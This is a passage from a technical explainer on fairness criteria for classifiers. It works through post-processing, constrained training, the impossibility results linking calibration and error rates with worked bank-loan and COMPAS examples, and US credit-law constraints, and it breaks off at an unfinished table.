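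Many of the failures occurred because some groups had very few people in the test data. The test data on re-offending included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single label could move the Native American group's rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the correction for demographic parity succeeded in 13 of the 14 high-gap cases instead of 9.

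The remaining failure involved a random forest that predicted school grades, where the correction widened the demographic parity gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. A random forest can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores for people in that data are a poor guide to its scores for new people, and thresholds based on them work poorly for new people too. When Narla chose the thresholds using people the model had not been trained on, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

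The evidence that corrections harm classifiers that are already nearly fair is weaker. The demographic parity gap grew in three such cases, but two of them came from one set of agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business. A bank with a small gap should still check on new data that a correction reduces it.

The gap between groups can also shrink while every group is treated worse. In data from the lending company Lending Club, one model initially flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. ThresholdOptimizer brought the ratio close to 1, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, when only 20% of all borrowers had defaulted. The fairness constraint wasn't solely responsible, because ThresholdOptimizer also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which the original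 model did not. It's therefore also unclear how much of the study's accuracy loss, which reached 15.9 points, came from the constraint.

### How good the underlying score must be

Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing works well if the score is close to ideal. The ideal score is each person's true probability of being positive, given all the available features and the group. For each group and each true outcome, compare the share of people above a threshold under the actual score with the share under the ideal one. Let d be the largest difference at any threshold. If losses range from 0 to 1, post-processing can produce a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity and has

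expected loss ≤ lowest expected loss of any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity + 2√2 × d.

If d is 0.01, for example, the corrected classifier makes at most 2.8 more mistakes per 100 people than the best possible classifier with equal false negative rates. The same bound holds for equalized odds. Even the best classifier that satisfies the criterion may make many mistakes, however. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using post-processing only when that is no longer possible.

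The correction can fail badly if the bank has discarded the probabilities and kept only accept-or-reject labels. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, shown here with specific numbers. Suppose half of applicants would repay, and the bank knows only each person's group and whether their payment record is good. Of the repayers, 95% belong to group 1 and 90% have a good record. Of the defaulters, 95% belong to group 0 and 90% have a bad record. Among people with the same outcome, group and payment record are unrelated.

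When the two clues conflict, group is the more reliable one, so the most accurate classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0. It is right 95% of the time, but its false negative rate is 0% in group 1 and 100% in group 0. Because it makes the same prediction for everyone in a group, post-processing can only give everyone in that group the same chance of a loan. Equal false negative rates then require the same chance in both groups, and the resulting decisions are right only half the time. Yet a rule that followed only the payment record would be right 90% of the time and have a false negative rate of 10% in both groups.

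Woodworth and colleagues present this example as a failure of post-processing for equalized odds, but the argument applies equally to equal opportunity. The example doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns scores. The true probability of repaying is 68% for someone in group 1 with a bad payment record and 32% for someone in group 0 with a good one. If the bank had kept these probabilities, it could have followed the payment record exactly by setting thresholds of 70% for group 1 and 30% for group 0.

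But keeping a score isn't always enough. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the bank to simple linear models, and the best one uses only group membership. After correction, its mean squared error is 0.25, no better than guessing. With the numbers above, another model in the same class satisfies equalized odds with an error of at most 0.09. Real models are always restricted in some way, because nobody can learn the ideal score from limited data. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally need to consider fairness during training. They propose training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then post-processing with the other half to reduce any remaining gap.

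### Building the constraint into training

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a general method for training classifiers under fairness constraints. For equal opportunity, each group's true positive rate must be within a chosen tolerance of the overall rate. The method looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies this constraint.

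They treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier and the other chooses a penalty λ for each constraint. The first player tries to minimise, and the second to maximise, the quantity

error rate + sum over constraints of λ × (gap − tolerance).

In practice, the algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and measures each group's true positive rate. If the rate in group B is too low, it increases the penalty on that constraint, so that rejecting a repayer in group B counts as a worse mistake. It then trains a new classifier with the new weights, and repeats the process until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. As with equalized odds by post-processing, two applicants with identical features can therefore get different decisions.

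The retraining step can use any learning algorithm that can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. The method requires people's group membership during training but not when it makes decisions. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with post-processing, which requires each new person's group and may miss the most accurate fair classifier. In the payment record example, constrained training could find the rule that follows the record. But their guarantee assumes that the learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest total weighted error in every round.

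AIF360, another open-source toolkit, includes a version of the method. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), this version supports equal opportunity, but the gap between two groups can be up to twice the tolerance the user sets, because one group's rate can be above the overall rate by the full tolerance while the other's is below it by the same amount. Someone who wants false negative rates to differ by no more than 5 points would therefore need to set the tolerance at 2.5 points. Even then, the gap may be larger among new people.

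### Group membership in American credit law

Lenders in the United States generally can't set different thresholds by race or sex. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), forbids them to consider either characteristic in any aspect of a credit transaction, though they may favour applicants aged 62 or over. Until 2026, the regulation also included an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 2026 removed that test and barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria in special purpose credit programmes, which are meant to help disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives the rule's effective date as 21 July. The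 regulation now also prohibits lenders from designing neutral criteria as proxies to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. That prohibition might expose constrained training to legal challenge, even though constrained training doesn't use group membership when making decisions. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued in October to overturn the changes. New Jersey still holds lenders liable for unjustified disparate effects under a state rule adopted in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block that rule, according to Romero's (2026) *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, and argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids.

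## Why calibration rules out equal false negative and false positive rates together

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that rates criminal defendants' risk of re-offending from 1 to 10. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used its ratings mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American news organisation ProPublica, compared ratings from 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the following two years. It treated a rating of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant would re-offend.

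| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended, rated 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Re-offended, rated 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| Did not re-offend, rated 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Did not re-offend, rated 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

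"Positive" here means re-offending, measured by a new arrest, so a false positive is the mistake that harms the defendant. Among people who did not re-offend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a rating of 5 or more. Among people who did re-offend, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as black defendants to have a low rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

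Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity because people who scored 5 or more re-offended at similar rates in both groups. It also objected that a cutoff of 5 was too low and inflated the false positive rates. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, raising the cutoff to 8 made the disparity worse, because black defendants who did not re-offend were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to be classified as high-risk.

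ProPublica's answer to the charge that it had neglected base rates was weaker. It cited likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and inferred that a white defendant with a high rating was more likely to re-offend than a black defendant with one. But by its own counts, 63% of black defendants with a high rating re-offended, compared with 59% of white defendants with one. A likelihood ratio measures how much a high rating raises the odds of re-offending, and black defendants in the data had higher odds to begin with.

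*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its dataset raised the overall two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also changed the predictive values, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

### An identity that links the rates

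ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, but the two measurements are not independent. As Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, any group with base rate p satisfies

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR is the false positive rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate.

To derive this, write the group's false positives in two ways. As a share of the whole group, they are (1 − p) × FPR. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Therefore

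(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity.

The formula holds for the bank's original classifier. Group A has a base rate of 60%, 80 false positives for 480 true positives, and a true positive rate of 80%, so its false positive rate is 0.6/0.4 × 80/480 × 0.8 = 20%. Group B's false positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 70/180 × 0.6 = 10%.

Now suppose that the positive predictive value is 80% and the false negative rate 20% in both groups. Only the base rates differ:

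- Group A: FPR = 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 30%
- Group B: FPR = 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 8.6%

In group A, the bank accepts 480 repayers and 120 of the 400 defaulters. In group B, it accepts 240 repayers and 60 of the 700 defaulters. The bank accepts twice as many repayers in group A, so equal predictive values require it to accept twice as many defaulters there too, even though group A has fewer defaulters. Equal false negative rates and predictive parity can therefore hold together when base rates differ, but the false positive rates must then differ. The ratio of group A's false positive rate to group B's equals the ratio of their odds of repaying, which is (0.6/0.4)/(0.3/0.7) = 3.5.

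Some rates satisfy the identity but are still out of the bank's reach. With its five-value score, the bank can't accept 240 repayers in group B without accepting at least 210 defaulters. It could still combine equal opportunity with predictive parity at a false negative rate of 40%. In group B, it would keep its original threshold, which gives a positive predictive value of 72%. To match that value in group A, it would have to make 100 avoidable bad loans, accepting 140 defaulters along with 360 repayers when its score is good enough to find 360 repayers with only 40 defaulters.

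When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier can equalise positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate only by making no false positives. If the bank never lends to anyone who would default, its positive predictive value is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Its false negative rate could be, say, 50% in both. Few real classifiers can accept applicants without any false positives.

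### How much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable

When base rates differ between groups, some difference in error rates is a direct consequence of predictive parity, as Chouldechova says of COMPAS, but predictive parity doesn't determine the size or direction of that difference. With exactly equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, COMPAS's false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91.

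Predictive parity was also compatible with equal false positive rates, which equal opportunity requires when release is the benefit. If both had held, black re-offenders would have been less likely than white re-offenders to receive a high rating, the reverse of what ProPublica found. The actual pattern arose because the same cutoff was applied to both groups. White defendants' ratings clustered at the low end while black defendants' ratings were spread evenly, so a cutoff of 5 gave high ratings to a larger share of black defendants, both among those who re-offended and among those who did not.

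Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, compares the share of each group that COMPAS flagged with the share that re-offended. COMPAS flagged 59% of all black defendants, and 51% of all black defendants re-offended. For white defendants, the shares were 35% and 39%. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, a classifier that makes both false positive and false negative errors can't equalise the ratio of these two shares between groups while also satisfying equalized odds, or while making both its positive and its negative predictions equally reliable across groups. Critics can therefore always find a measure on which such a classifier looks biased. Miconi adds that this doesn't excuse real discrimination, because a mathematical limit on fairness doesn't show that any particular disparity was unavoidable.

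### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, which covers calibration itself. They ask whether a score can meet three conditions:

- It is calibrated within each group.
- Truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

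Risk scores can be calibrated within each group and also have equal false negative and false positive rates across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features allow perfect prediction. This theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates of risk as much as to a computer's.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. They first extend the two error rates to scores:

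c_fn = average of (1 − S) among truly positive people,

c_fp = average of S among truly negative people,

where S is a person's score. These are the generalised false negative rate and the generalised false positive rate. If every score is 0 or 1, they are the ordinary error rates. Otherwise, they count partial errors: a repayer with a score of 0.9 adds a tenth of a false negative, and a repayer with a score of 0.2 adds eight tenths. No threshold is involved.

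For the bank's five-value score, they are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of repayers | 0.761 | 0.540 |
| Average score of defaulters | 0.358 | 0.197 |
| Generalised false negative rate, c_fn | 0.239 | 0.460 |
| Generalised false positive rate, c_fp | 0.358 | 0.197 |

Pleiss and colleagues write μ for a group's base rate. In a calibrated group, the average score must equal μ, because a fraction s of the people who score s are truly positive, so the scores add up to the number of truly positive people. Splitting the average by outcome gives

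μ × (1 − c_fn) + (1 − μ) × c_fp = μ.

Subtracting μ from both sides and rearranging gives

c_fn = ((1 − μ)/μ) × c_fp.

On a graph with c_fp on the horizontal axis and c_fn on the vertical axis, this is a straight line through the origin. Every calibrated score for group A lies on a line with slope 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and every one for group B on a line with slope 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The table's figures fit these lines, since 0.67 × 0.358 = 0.239 and 2.33 × 0.197 = 0.460, allowing for rounding.

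If the two groups had equal generalised error rates, they would be at the same point on the graph. Their lines have different slopes and meet only at the origin, where both error rates are zero. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, prediction must then be perfect, with every defaulter given a score of exactly 0 and every repayer a score of exactly 1.

If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide. The bank can then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score. Kleinberg and colleagues show that only some populations allow a more informative score that meets the conditions.

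The far end of each line represents an uninformative score that gives everyone in the group the base rate, at (0.6, 0.4) for group A and (0.3, 0.7) for group B. As a calibrated score becomes more informative, it moves along the line towards the origin, and both of its generalised error rates fall. The bank could equalise c_fn by bringing the two groups to the same height on the graph, but their values of c_fp would still differ.

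This result restricts the scores, but not every decision that people make with them. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains that thresholds on a calibrated score can produce equal ordinary error rates if the two groups' ROC curves cross at the right point, which would be a coincidence in practice. The bank can also use a lottery among the top-scoring applicants in group A to match the error rates that a threshold of 0.5 gives in group B. The scores are still calibrated, but the accept-or-reject labels no longer mean the same thing in each group, because 90% of accepted applicants repay in group A and only 72% in group B.

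### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real scores are never exactly calibrated, and few people would insist on exactly equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose that each of the three conditions holds to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or truly positive people have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

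f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The bank's base rates differ by 30 percentage points, so its repayers would need an average score of at least 0.895 in both groups, far above the actual 0.761 and 0.540. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is 0.318, which is more than the difference in base rates. The base rates then count as approximately equal, and the theorem no longer restricts the bank's scores. The approximate version shows that allowing very small violations doesn't avoid the conflict, but it is of little use to someone who would accept moderate ones.

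If the score is exactly calibrated, the algebra behind the lines gives a simpler and often stronger limit. Suppose that neither generalised error rate differs between the groups by more than η. Then in each group,

c_fn + c_fp ≤ η / |μ_A − μ_B|.

Calibration makes the groups' average scores differ by exactly as much as their base rates do. If the groups had identical error rates, their average scores would differ by only (1 − c_fn − c_fp) times that amount. Differences in the error rates must account for the rest, and they can account for at most η.

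If the bank allowed differences of 5 percentage points, the sum of the two generalised error rates could be at most 0.05/0.3 = 0.17 in either group. The sum is currently 0.60 in group A and 0.66 in group B, so the bank would need a far better score. For groups whose base rates differ by 12 points, like the black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, the limit would be about 0.41. If the base rates differed by less than 5 points, there would be no conflict, because even the uninformative score that gives everyone their group's base rate would meet the tolerance.

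### Weaker forms of calibration

The geometric proof uses calibration only to fix each group's average score, which suggests that a weaker condition would create the same conflict. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove this for base rate tracking in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Base rate tracking requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. A score that averages 0.65 in group A and 0.35 in group B satisfies it, even though the score overestimates repayment by 5 percentage points in both.

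A short calculation shows why this doesn't help. If both groups have the same generalised error rates, their average scores differ by

(μ_A − μ_B) × (1 − c_fn − c_fp).

Base rate tracking requires the difference between the groups' average scores to equal μ_A − μ_B. When the base rates differ, c_fn + c_fp must therefore be zero, so prediction is again perfect. A developer therefore can't avoid the conflict by letting scores run too high or too low by the same amount in every group.

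COMPAS ratings can't be calibrated in the strict sense because they are not probabilities. A rating of 7, for example, doesn't mean a 70% chance of re-offending. Chouldechova uses another weaker sense when she describes the ratings as approximately calibrated. She means that people with the same rating re-offended at about the same rate in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) call this property sufficiency in *The Pokémon Theorem*, and prove that it conflicts with separation, the requirement that scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome.

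The proof replaces each rating with the re-offending rate of the people who receive it. The result is a calibrated score, and people who had the same rating still have the same score. If the original ratings satisfied separation, the new score does too, so its average among re-offenders is the same in both groups, and so is its average among people who do not re-offend. The theorem for calibrated scores then implies that prediction must be perfect if the groups' base rates differ.

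### Which criteria can be combined

*Maximal fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examines which combinations of seven common criteria for yes-or-no classifiers are still possible given the impossibility results. The criteria are equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, demographic parity, predictive parity, equal reliability of negative predictions, equal accuracy and treatment equality. Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group.

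A combination of criteria counts as possible here if it can hold over a range of unequal base rates while every cell of the confusion tables can still vary. All 21 pairs pass this test, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three do, and no set of four does. Twelve of the possible combinations (seven pairs and the five sets of three) cannot be extended with another criterion from the list.

Equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold, and together they guarantee treatment equality. When both groups have a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, the bank makes 120 errors of each kind in group A and 60 of each kind in group B, so the ratio of false negatives to false positives is 1 in both groups. However, equal opportunity and predictive parity cannot both hold if false positive rates must also be equal.

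A classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and equal accuracy if its false negative rate equals its false positive rate. If both rates are 20% in each group, the bank is right 80% of the time in each, but its positive predictive value is 85.7% in group A and 63.2% in group B.

Some combinations of fairness criteria are possible but not useful. Defrance and De Bie also list equalized odds with demographic parity as a possible combination. When base rates differ, this combination requires the bank to accept repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which it could do by choosing applicants at random. A developer would need to check that a permitted combination still allows a classifier with some predictive power. The journal version, *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (2025), presents the search for compatible criteria as a "Possibility Theorem" alongside the impossibility results.

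### Every finite list of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola point out that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and shown that these definitions couldn't all hold at once. Their own theorem instead concerns whether satisfying a list of criteria, even compatible ones, can prove that a classifier is fair.

The theorem concerns criteria that compare the average of some function of people's features between two groups. In demographic parity, for example, the function is 1 for people the classifier accepts and 0 for everyone else. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among truly positive people only. According to the theorem, if the groups' features have different distributions, the groups will violate at least one such criterion, no matter which finite list of others they satisfy.

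Suppose half of one group earns £40,000 and the other half £60,000, while half of a second group earns £20,000 and the other half £80,000. Both groups have an average income of £50,000, so a test that compares averages would not distinguish them, but one that compares average squared incomes would. Other pairs of groups could match on both measures and still differ in other ways.

In their proof, Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the two distributions as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion corresponds to one direction in that space, and the groups satisfy it if the difference vector has no component in that direction. Two groups with different distributions can satisfy any finite number of these criteria and still violate the one that corresponds to the direction of the difference vector itself.

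Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this result doesn't depend on unequal base rates. Its conclusion is also weaker in an important respect, because the criteria on the list may be compatible with each other, and the one left over may measure something that nobody has reason to care about. The result sets a demanding standard for certifying fairness, under which any difference between the groups' distributions counts as a failure. A lender that only wants equal false negative rates at one threshold can check that criterion directly.

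Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the criteria that would capture as much of the variation as possible in three datasets. In the COMPAS data, two such criteria were enough to make the remaining difference between black and white defendants too small to measure. These criteria were chosen mathematically and aren't the familiar fairness measures, so the result doesn't mean that checking false negative and false positive rates would have been enough.

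Matsui Smola and Smola connect their theorem to the older ones by considering infinite lists. Checking error rates at every possible threshold, for example, certifies separation. Checking acceptance rates at every threshold certifies independence, which means that scores have the same distribution in both groups whatever the outcomes. Together with sufficiency, these make three standards that a score could meet, and when base rates differ, each pair leads to a dead end:

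| Standards required together | What unequal base rates leave |
|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect prediction |
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | No score at all |

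## Keeping calibration while equalising only false negative rates

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect calibrated score can't equalise both generalised error rates, but it may be able to equalise the generalised false negative rate (the average of one minus the score among people who would repay). Pleiss and colleagues worked out when this is possible and what has to be given up to achieve it.

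Calibration is worth some sacrifice because, as *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, if people with the same score have different true risks depending on their group, decisions based on the score are less justified for one group than for the other.

### Withholding scores from the better-predicted group

Suppose groups A and B have base rates of 60% and 30%, and the bank's calibrated scores give them generalised false negative rates of 0.20 and 0.35. If the bank can't improve its score for group B, it can only equalise the rates by raising group A's to 0.35. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of a randomly chosen share of group A with the group's base rate, 0.6, and leaving all other scores unchanged.

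The new scores are still calibrated. The people whose scores the bank withheld are a random sample of group A, so 60% of them would repay, which matches their new score of 0.6. The people who still have a score of 0.9 are a random sample of those who had it before, so 90% of them would repay.

If the bank withheld every score in group A, the group's generalised false negative rate would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. Withholding a share α gives

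(1 − α) × 0.20 + α × 0.40.

For this to equal 0.35, α must be (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.75, so the bank has to withhold three quarters of group A's scores. The generalised false positive rate rises in the same proportion, from 0.30 to 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.525.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised false negative rate | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Generalised false positive rate | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.15 |

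Nobody in group B has a better score than before. Group A's scores are worse on both measures, and the gap in generalised false positive rates has grown from 0.15 to 0.375.

The method works only if group B's rate is no higher than the rate group A would have with no information. If group B's rate were 0.50, the method would fail, because withholding every score in group A would raise that group's rate only to 0.40. It fails for the same reason with the bank's five-value score, which gives rates of 0.239 for group A and 0.460 for group B. The bank couldn't equalise generalised false positive rates instead, because group A's is 0.358 and withholding every score in group B would raise that group's rate only to 0.30.

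A cleverer method wouldn't do better. In a calibrated group with base rate μ, the two rates are

c_fn = (1 − μ) − Var(S)/μ,

c_fp = μ − Var(S)/(1 − μ),

where Var(S) is the variance of the scores. Both rates depend only on the base rate and on how spread out the scores are, so fixing one rate fixes the other. Any calibrated score that gives group A a generalised false negative rate of 0.35 must also give it a generalised false positive rate of 0.525. The bank could reduce the variance in a less arbitrary way, for instance by merging neighbouring scores, but it would end up with the same two rates. Nor could both groups meet at a lower rate, because the proof assumes that no available calibrated score for group B has a rate below 0.35.

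Pleiss and colleagues prove the same for any single weighted sum of the two rates. If the bank also equalises a different weighted sum, it can keep calibration only with perfect predictions. They call their method unsatisfactory because it makes predictions strictly worse for one group and chooses at random whose information the bank ignores.

Matsui Smola and Smola found a similar one-sided effect when they required decisions to have equal error rates, without requiring calibration. They measured how informative a decision rule was by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. On ten random splits of each of three datasets, the best rule with equal error rates was as informative for the harder-to-predict group as any threshold on its score. Requiring equal error rates made decisions less informative only for the group that was easier to predict.

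Another drawback of withholding is that equal generalised false negative rates don't guarantee equal false negative rates in actual decisions. Generalised rates are averages of scores, while loan decisions also depend on the threshold the bank chooses. At a threshold of 0.5, everyone in group A whose score the bank withheld gets a loan, because their score is now 0.6. Group A's ordinary false negative rate therefore falls to a quarter of what it was, and if it was already lower than the other group's, the gap in wrongful rejections widens. At a threshold of 0.7, the bank rejects all of these people, so group A's false negative rate is at least 75%.

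### The experiments of 2017

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets and compared it with post-processing for equalized odds, which gives up calibration.

The first was census data with 14 features, from which their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They equalised the generalised false negative rates of women and men, so that a recruiter using the predictions wouldn't underestimate one sex's salaries more than the other's. They could do this while keeping the scores approximately calibrated, but it raised both error rates for men and widened the gap in generalised false positive rates. Post-processing for equalized odds approximately matched both rates between the sexes, but the scores were no longer calibrated.

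The second dataset covered 906 adults, and the task was to predict heart conditions in middle-aged and older people. The researchers equalised a weighted error that counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive. The two groups' weighted errors were already almost equal, so the method had little to change. This was the only one of the three experiments in which keeping calibration did little harm. Even here, equal weighted errors left the two age groups with different mixtures of false negatives and false positives.

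The third experiment tried to equalise generalised false positive rates between black and white defendants in COMPAS ratings. This was infeasible because, even if every white defendant had been given the base rate for white defendants as a score, their generalised false positive rate would still have been lower than that of black defendants. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that the most useful change would be a better score for the group with the higher error rate.

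The toolkit AIF360 includes a version of the withholding method. *BiMi Sheets* describes it as offering no guarantee of fairness and sacrificing performance for one group.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Applicants experience the bank's decision rather than the average score of people like them. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore require only the score to be calibrated and only the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. They also require the same cutoff for both groups.

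Reich and Vijaykumar start with any decision rule that has equal error rates and construct scores from its decisions. In each group, everyone the rule accepts gets a score equal to the share of the group's accepted members who would repay, and everyone it rejects gets a score equal to the share of the group's rejected members who would repay. These scores are calibrated by definition. A common cutoff reproduces the decisions if, in each group, it lies above the lower score and no higher than the upper score. They also prove that if a cutoff fails this condition, no calibrated score can produce those decisions at that cutoff.

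The bank's best rule with equalized odds, which used a lottery in group A, passes this test at a cutoff of 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: repayers, defaulters | 440, 74 | 220, 130 |
| New score if accepted | 0.856 | 0.629 |
| Rejected: repayers, defaulters | 160, 326 | 80, 570 |
| New score if rejected | 0.329 | 0.123 |
| False negative rate | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| False positive rate | 18.6% | 18.6% |
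| Generalised false negative rate | 0.285 | 0.506 |
| Generalised false positive rate | 0.427 | 0.217 |

The last two rows show why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. The theorem rules out a calibrated score whose averages are equal across groups both among repayers and among defaulters, and this score's averages differ in both cases. Equal error rates only require the same share of repayers, and the same share of defaulters, to be above the cutoff in each group. How far above it they are affects the averages but not the decisions. In both groups 73.3% of repayers are above 0.5, but those repayers score 0.856 in group A and 0.629 in group B. This is also consistent with Chouldechova's identity for yes-or-no labels, because those two scores are the positive predictive values, and they are unequal.

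This score also discards information. Group B's accepted applicants include 100 people whose original score was 0.4. A lender who knew that would turn them down, but the new score doesn't distinguish them from better risks. Reich and Vijaykumar show that any calibrated score derived from another calibrated score has the same average and can't be more spread out, so their method, like withholding, can only remove information from the original score. With equal error rates, the bank also still makes 444 wrong decisions instead of 390.

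The bank doesn't need to limit each group to two scores, however. It could keep the score of 0.9 for the 100 people in group B who have it and give the 250 who score 0.6 or 0.4 a common score. Of those 250, 130 would repay, so their common score would be 0.52, still above the cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar's method first finds the error rates with the lowest loss, then calculates the calibrated score that achieves them with the least change to the original score. This usually involves some randomness.

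The cutoff also has to be known in advance. If a more cautious lender applied a cutoff of 0.7 to the scores in the table, it would accept the same 514 people in group A and nobody in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar suggest leaving a gap in the scores around the expected cutoff, so that small changes to the cutoff don't affect who is accepted, but this makes the scores less accurate and the conditions harder to meet.

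They applied the method to the COMPAS ratings of 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County. They coded not re-offending as the positive outcome and gave a low-risk label to people whose score corresponded to at least a 54% chance of not re-offending. The resulting labels had equal error rates for both races, and the scores remained calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found their calibrated compromise infeasible for COMPAS because it equalised average scores instead of labels.

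Their second test concerned lending and equalised only true positive rates, as equal opportunity requires. They used survey answers to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, and compared people who had studied beyond secondary school with those who had not. They assumed that a bad loan costs ten times as much as a missed good one, which puts the cutoff at 10/11.

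| Score | False negative rate, more educated | False negative rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no constraint | 20.5% | 33.9% | 0.517 |
| All features, calibrated with equal opportunity | 27.3% | 27.3% | 0.532 |
| Without sensitive features, no constraint | 39.7% | 48.2% | 0.591 |

Equal opportunity raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and keeping the score calibrated did not raise it further. As in the bank example, some of the gain for one group came from treating creditworthy people in the other group less favourably. The researchers tuned and evaluated the adjustment on the same data, so the false negative rates might not be exactly equal for new applicants.

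The last row represents lenders who leave out sensitive information in the hope of being fair. Here, leaving it out made things worse for creditworthy people in both groups. But this version had only about 800 features, compared with around 2,000 in the full data, so the result mainly shows the benefit of having more information. The unconstrained score on the full data also did much better than this version.

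Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also start from calibrated scores, but they want the decisions to be equally reliable in both groups, so that accepted people are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, and so are rejected people. A single cutoff generally doesn't do this. On American credit scores, the most accurate decisions were right 88.2% of the time, but 91% of accepted white people would repay, compared with 79% of accepted black people. Benger and Ligett's method raised the figure for black people to 91% and lowered accuracy to 86.8%. It can also find the decisions closest to equalized odds among all those that are equally reliable in both groups.

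### Adding information instead of discarding it

Withholding treats the quality of group B's scores as fixed. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) argue in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* that part of the apparent downside of fairness arises because decision-makers know less about some groups than others, and that they should try to learn more about those groups.

The central concept is refinement. A calibrated score refines an older one if, for every old score v, the people who had that score receive new scores that average v. The new score splits people who used to look alike into better and worse risks without changing the average risk assigned to them as a group.

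Suppose the bank obtains the rent records of group B applicants whose scores are 0.6 or 0.4.

| Old score | Applicants | Would repay | Better risks after the split | Worse risks after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
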